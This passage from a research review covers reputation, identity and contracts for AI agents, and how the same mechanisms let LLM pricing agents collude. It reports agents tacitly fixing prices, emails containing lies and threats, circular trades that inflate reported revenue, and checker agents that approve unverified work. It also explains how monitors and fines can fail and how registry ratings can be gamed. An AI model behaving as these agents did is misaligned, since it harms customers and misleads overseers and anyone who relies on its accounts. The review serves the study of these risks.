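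Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analyzed what happens when players can change names freely. Their game is the running example with 1 subtracted from every payoff. Players meet at random, everyone can see the history of every name, and after each round newcomers replace a fixed share α of the players. If nobody can change names and players stay for at least two rounds on average, a mild rule sustains full cooperation: players cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous round.

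If players can take new names at will, a defector escapes that punishment by coming back as a newcomer. In theory, players could still sustain cooperation by agreeing that any defection ends it for good, but a single mistake or malicious player would then end cooperation for everyone.

A sturdier solution is to make newcomers pay dues by cooperating with established players who sometimes defect against them. Each of these defections leaves the newcomer with 0 points instead of 2 but gains the established player only 1, so 1 point is lost overall. If players tend to stay for a long time, established players need to defect against newcomers only about half the time. A player who starts again then loses about 1 point on average, as much as a defection gains.

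Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than dues. The loss is a share α/(2 − α) of the gains from cooperation, where α is the share of players who leave after each round. This is about 5% if a tenth of the players leave and 11% if a fifth leave. Dues would therefore be more wasteful in a market where owners often replace their agents.

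Charging money for a name avoids mistreating newcomers, but no single price suits everyone. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, poor players value money 100 times as much as rich players do, and players stay for ten rounds on average. A fee worth 1 point to a rich player is worth 100 to a poor player, who can expect to gain only 10 points from cooperating over their stay. A deposit that honest players get back would be fairer, but some authority has to decide who forfeits it, which again requires detecting dishonesty reliably.

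Friedman and Resnick propose a certified name that each person can get only once in a given community. An intermediary checks who is applying and certifies the name without seeing it. They compare this to signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the letter inside. Other players know that the holder can't get a second certified name, and they can refuse to cooperate with anyone who doesn't have a certified name. For agents, the limit would have to apply to the person or company behind them, because an owner can create new agents at will.

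### What does an agent's record describe?

A person stays the same person from one deal to the next, but an agent can keep its name while its model, prompt, tools or owner changes. Any of these changes can make its old record misleading. Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiments showed how far a change of prompt alone can shift a model's cooperation, so an owner could earn a good record with one prompt and then exploit it with another.

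*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) therefore argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, model or software version, service address, spending authority, permitted tasks and past behaviour. To predict what an agent will do, a partner needs to know whether the agent's model or prompt has changed since it earned its record. The record must also follow the owner to deter harmful changes, because the owner would otherwise discard the agent and start another.

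An agent's owner can also change. ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of agents, represents each agent as a transferable token. The registry clears the agent's payment address on transfer, but ratings attach to the token's number, so whoever acquires the token also acquires its ratings. This can have a benefit. Friedman and Resnick cite work by Tadelis in which the chance to sell a good name gives its owner a reason to behave well until the end, though trade in names also makes them less informative.

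Many copies of one agent may run at once. Chan and colleagues use "agent instance" for a model set up for a particular user, with its own history, memory and tools, and they note that instances of the same model can behave differently. If each instance has a separate record, an owner can let one ruin its record and keep using the rest. If ten instances share a record and one defects, the owner gains 1 point but loses 10 in the next round if partners then refuse all ten.

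However, a shared record has to be up to date. Suppose a defection becomes visible only after L rounds, and partners then permanently refuse to deal with the agent. A defector earns 3 in each of those rounds and 1 afterwards, so cooperating is better only if δᴸ is above 1/2, where δ is the continuation probability. If δ is 0.9, the threat of refusal still deters defection with a delay of six rounds, but not seven. Copies of an agent that make many deals before anyone posts a rating could defect in all of them.

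Providers may also be able to find an agent's owner without every agent being registered in advance. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes putting a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, into content that the agent processes. The agent's provider can then search for the canary to find the account responsible. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly on real agents whose owners weren't trying to hide. Canaries carried by the meaning of a text survived paraphrasing, and owners who tried to filter them out made their agents worse at their tasks. The method needs the provider's help, so it is less useful for agents that people run on their own computers.

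### What exists in 2026?

All the parts described below have published designs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour by agents as less mature than other parts. Xiong and colleagues measured how far payments and records had developed on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, by 13 May 2026.

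| Part | In use by then? | What the measurements show |
|---|---|---|
| x402 payments | Yes | Payments settle, but on the ledger they look like any other authorised USDC transfer, so nobody can count them exactly |
| Escrow in the Agent Commerce Protocol | Yes, on Base | Money passes through one shared smart contract; the study didn't assess how well evaluators judge work |
| ERC-8004 identity registry | Yes, with 173,473 registrations | Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file listing a service |
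| ERC-8004 reputation registry | Yes, with over 150,000 ratings | Ratings are cheap to fake and rarely come with evidence |
| ERC-8004 validation registry, for independent checks of an agent's work | No | Nothing to measure |

Like x402, Stripe's Machine Payments Protocol gives access to a service once payment succeeds. Mastercard's Agent Pay lets an agent use a card within limits its user has approved, but Zhang and colleagues consider it a poor fit for frequent small payments because the card network has to authorise each one. Smart-contract wallets can also cap what an agent spends or restrict whom it pays. Such limits reduce a principal's losses, but someone who hijacks the agent can still make any payment the rules allow.

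The reputation registry performed worst. Anyone except an agent's owner or authorised operator can rate it, and an owner can get around this rule with a new account. The registry doesn't require reviewers to have dealt with the agent. They choose their own scale, and Xiong and colleagues found the same label, "review", on scores out of 5 and scores out of 100. The registry's built-in summary takes the plain average of whichever ratings the user selects, and a single rating can be almost any number. If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, one further rating of

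(n + 1)τ − nm

moves the mean to any target τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to 0.

Capping ratings at 100 wouldn't help much. Half of the agents Xiong and colleagues examined on each blockchain would have needed at most one extra rating of 100 to reach an average of 90. Posting a rating typically cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base, where the median agent's traced income was 259 times the cost of the rating that could change its score.

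At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Reviewers' failure to attach evidence doesn't fully explain this, because only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of transfer that x402 uses. Even payments with evidence were hard to connect to a registered agent. Of the 669 ratings on Base that cited an x402 payment, 668 traced to the Agent Commerce Protocol's escrow, which paid addresses that no registered agent had declared as a payment address.

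Many reviewers seem to be the same people under different names. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose first funds traced back to a common source. These made up 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. A common source isn't proof, since strangers can buy their first coins from the same exchange. But the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, giving similar scores with the same labels, which looks more like automation than independent reviewing. Without the flagged reviewers' ratings, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have no ratings.

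ERC-8004's specification does warn against averaging everybody's ratings. It leaves users to choose which reviewers to trust and other services to calculate better scores. Xiong and colleagues object that no general system for rating the reviewers exists yet, and that a better formula can't make up for ratings with no evidence behind them. Other data are consistent with this. An early snapshot, *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026), contains only 980 ratings from 197 addresses. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* cites a separate study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, which found many registrations but little activity.

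In the running example, reputation can deter defection only if partners know a player's true record more than half the time. If a defector can hide a bad record by buying praise, that condition fails even though everyone can read the registry.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians instead of averages, requiring proof of a real transaction, and making influence more expensive when more money depends on a score. They would also limit influence per principal rather than per account, so that one person couldn't gain influence by posting as a hundred reviewers. This requires a way to tell which accounts belong to the same principal, which Friedman and Resnick's certified names could provide without revealing who the reviewers are. Xiong and colleagues haven't tested these changes or their effect on honest newcomers with no transactions to show.

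### Mechanism cards

A platform designer needs to know these requirements before choosing a mechanism. Tewolde proposes a "mechanism card", based on the model cards that AI companies publish about their systems. The card would list the infrastructure a mechanism needs, its formal model and guarantees, the version researchers tested, its performance and any safety failures they saw.

The card for the running contract would include the conditions that make cooperation dominant: the enforcer can collect 1.5 from a defector, and the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by more than 2/3. It would also include the contracts' average score in CoopEval, with a note that the test program had access to every action and made every payment. That score wouldn't be a reliable guide to results on a platform that detects only 60% of defections. The card for a reputation system would have to include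 the cost of a new name, how quickly ratings appear and what evidence they require.

Someone also has to check the cards. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without. A mechanism's designer has a similar interest in a favourable card, so the detection rates and failures listed on it should come from someone who doesn't profit when a platform adopts the mechanism.

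## Can the same mechanisms help agents collude against others?

A mechanism can work as its card describes and still do harm, because the guarantees count only the welfare of the agents taking part. In Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem, contracts maximise the total welfare of the agents who sign them, not of everyone affected. Tewolde therefore argues that evaluations should examine who benefits from cooperation and who is made worse off by it.

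### A contract that fixes prices

Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price:

| | Other prices high | Other prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **Price high** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Price low** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever the other seller does, the low price earns 1 more, so both choose it and each earns 2. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means keeping prices high. Now suppose they sign a contract under which a seller who charges the low price pays the other 2:

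| | Other prices high | Other prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **Price high** | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **Price low** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

The high price now earns 1 more in both cases, so it is dominant, and both sellers gain by signing. But the tables leave out the customers. Suppose they gain 8 in total from buying at low prices and only 2 at high ones:

| | Sellers | Customers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low prices** | 4 | 8 | 12 |
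| **High prices** | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The sellers gain 4, the customers lose 6, and total welfare falls by 2.

The other mechanisms can support this cartel too. A seller who keeps its price high loses 1 and earns the other seller 3, so this is a donation game and the earlier formulas apply. With public records, the cartel can last if the continuation probability is above 1/3. If the sellers instead swap shares of their profits, each has to give the other just over a quarter. Both thresholds are lower than in the running example, so the cartel is easier to sustain.

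Human cartels have used similar penalties. *Swimming in Dark Water* (2026) describes a Swiss cartel that divided up contracts and deterred cheating by threatening to cut members off from asphalt. Bids had matched or exceeded engineers' estimates, but after the cartel collapsed, the lowest bids were about 30 percentage points below them.

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define AI collusion broadly as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Their main example is markets, which need competition to be efficient. They report that after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. These algorithms weren't language models, but the case shows that the problem also occurs outside simulations. Hammond and colleagues also worry about safety methods that rely on AI systems not cooperating, such as having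 one model check another's work.

### Collusion without contracts or payments

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits. Their prompts told them to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion, and the agents couldn't exchange messages.

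With costs of 1, the equilibrium price for a single period was 1.47, and a monopolist controlling both firms would have charged 1.92. Agents whose prompt mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales charged 1.69 on average. Agents whose prompt instead repeated the goal of profit charged even more, and their combined profits came close to a monopolist's. Fish and colleagues repeated the test with the second prompt and GPT-5.2 in February 2026, and the price averaged 1.79.

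Fear of price wars partly explains these prices. An agent charged substantially more when Fish and colleagues replaced its notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. But the agents didn't weigh future profits as the theory predicts. Telling them to prefer earlier profits should have made a cartel harder to sustain, yet the average price stayed at 1.69.

Agents can also collude by dividing up a market. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents did this without being told to when they chose quantities of several goods.

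Most of these tests used near-identical agents, which may make collusion easier than it would be in a real market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long horizon.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
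| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to competitors' past prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents of different sizes (32 and 14 billion parameters) | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in the agents' goals and information weakened collusion, but a difference in model size didn't. When the models differed in size, the larger one set the price and the smaller one followed. Adding sellers eventually helped customers, though three sellers reached higher prices than two.

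Sellers can charge too much by mistake, so high prices alone don't show that the agents have formed a stable cartel. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested how one seller responds when the other cheats. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared the other seller's response with its behaviour in the original. In an enforced cartel, the response is strong enough to make cheating unprofitable.

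Of the nine prompted pricing agents tested, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a seller maximising its current profit would have matched about 37% of it. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit wasn't significantly above the competitive level. These sessions were at most half as long as those of Fish and colleagues, and prices in two of them were still falling at period 100.

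The results also weaken one of Fish and colleagues' arguments. They had found that a firm's price tended to follow its rival's earlier price, which is consistent with punishment. But Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent that was told to consider only the current period and so had no reason to punish.

Tran and Yu also used reinforcement learning to train two versions of a small Qwen model, one against a scripted rival that copied its last price and the other against one that kept undercutting it. Both versions learned to charge about twice their costs, and when paired with copies of themselves, they earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But the first version didn't respond when its copy cut its price by 10%, so the copy profited from undercutting. The second version matched the cut, which made undercutting unprofitable in four of nine training runs. A contract could deter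 undercutting in the first pair through an automatic fine, which works even if the other seller never reacts.

### Do payments, contracts or reputation make collusion worse?

Researchers have hardly tested whether cooperation mechanisms also help agents collude against third parties. Tewolde describes this question as ongoing work. The sellers in these pricing experiments met repeatedly and usually saw each other's prices, but they couldn't sign binding contracts or pay each other. None of the experiments compares the same sellers with and without such a mechanism.

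There is still reason to expect contracts to help a cartel. The sellers face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and contracts greatly increased cooperation in CoopEval's version of that game. The actions in CoopEval had only neutral labels, so the models could not tell whether cooperating would hurt anyone outside the game.

Models might refuse to collude if they knew about the customers. In an early test by Fish and colleagues, Claude 2.1 refused to continue setting prices in two of three runs, in one case citing concern for consumers. But we can't rely on a model's stated principles alone. GPT-4 told a user that it wouldn't help sellers collude, although GPT-4 agents had kept prices high in the experiments.

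The closest evidence on payments comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which typically four agents run competing vending machines for a year and can send each other emails, money and products. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails from 13 models. The agents' instructions neither encouraged nor forbade collusion. A classifier labelled 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, and about a fifth of these, or roughly one in 40 of all emails, involved collusion. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed that competitors charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and offered to share supplier contacts.

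When agents promised to transfer money or goods in misaligned emails, they kept 57% of those promises, compared with 32% in neutral emails. They can therefore back a harmful proposal with real transfers. But the misaligned emails also included lies, manipulation and threats, so the figure isn't specific to collusion. Li and colleagues also didn't run a version without transfers, so it's unclear whether transfers strengthened collusion.

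Transfers can harm outsiders even when they cancel out. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six agents ran a simulated coffee supply chain for 90 days. Under pressure to meet performance targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades, in which goods or money return to where they started but the sales inflate reported revenue or profit. This would mislead anyone who relied on the companies' accounts. The trades required the other agent's agreement, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused them.

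The closest evidence on reputation comes from Keppo and colleagues, who found that unequal access to past prices weakened collusion. A public record of prices could strengthen collusion by making it easier for sellers to detect undercutting. This is an inference, because the sellers in that study faced the same competitors throughout and had no reputation to carry to new partners.

### What would safeguards cost?

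A platform could require agents to register their contracts. A regulator could easily recognise a cartel from a contract that fines sellers for charging low prices. But publishing every contract would expose legitimate trade secrets, such as what a shop pays its supplier, and could give sellers the information they need to coordinate. Showing contracts only to a regulator would reduce both problems, though it still wouldn't catch agents that keep prices high without a contract.

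A platform could also restrict what contracts may say. Banning payments that depend on the prices charged to customers would rule out the cartel contract above, but sellers could agree to limit output instead. Banning output limits too would prevent fishing crews from fining anyone who catches more than their share. The platform has to judge each clause by its effect, since the same wording can protect a shared resource or raise prices.

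Another option is to let affected parties veto a contract. In the cartel example, customers would demand at least 6 to accept high prices, but the sellers gain only 4, so the two sides couldn't agree. If the sellers gained 4 and customers lost only 1, the sellers could compensate the customers and still benefit. But with thousands of customers, asking everyone would be slow, and a single customer could block a good contract by demanding too much. A representative could negotiate for all of them, but somebody would have to choose one who shared their interests.

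Monitoring outcomes can catch collusion that involves no contract. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested this kind of governance in simulated markets with six model configurations and 90 runs per condition. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without governance, 44.4% with only a rule in the prompt, and 5.6% with publicly stated rules backed by enforcement, including fines. Fines can therefore deter collusion or sustain it, depending on who sets the terms.

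But a monitor needs to know what prices would be under competition. Experimenters can calculate these prices because they write the demand function, but regulators usually have to estimate them. The engineers who prepared estimates during the Swiss cartel had come to treat its prices as normal, so comparing bids with their estimates would not have revealed the inflated prices. A monitor that sets its price limit too low could fine sellers whose costs have risen.

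Researchers disagree about whether the monitor also needs to find out why prices are high. Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm consumers however they arise. Tran and Yu reply that an enforced cartel and a misreading of the market need different remedies. Before training, their small Qwen model charged far more than a monopolist would and earned less than it would have under competition. A seller like that needs a better pricing agent, while breaking up a cartel requires removing whatever punishes undercutting. Tran and Yu's test can distinguish the two cases, but it requires a copy of the market or a realistic simulation of it.

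Monitoring messages can interfere more directly with useful cooperation. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), an overseer read the sellers' messages and punished collusion by permanently limiting their messages to five characters. Cahyono (2026) reports in *Sticky Collusion* that this reduced coordination. But the limit would also stop sellers from making legitimate arrangements, such as combining their orders to meet a supplier's minimum.

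Penalties may also work less well once agents have begun to collude. Cahyono studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work and had learned to accept it without the evidence the rules required. Fining agents 10 points per violation, without explanation, left three models colluding in 66%, 100% and 98% of episodes, compared with 83%, 100% and 100% without the fine. Adding an audit message that named the violation reduced collusion to 19% for GPT-6-Luna, but only to 82% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 86% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

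The rules in that experiment were impossible to satisfy, because the required evidence didn't fit in a message. When Cahyono removed the length limit, the agents rejected nearly all the faulty work he planted. Some apparent collusion may therefore be a workaround for a badly designed rule, and correcting the rule would interfere less with legitimate cooperation than restricting what agents can say or sign.
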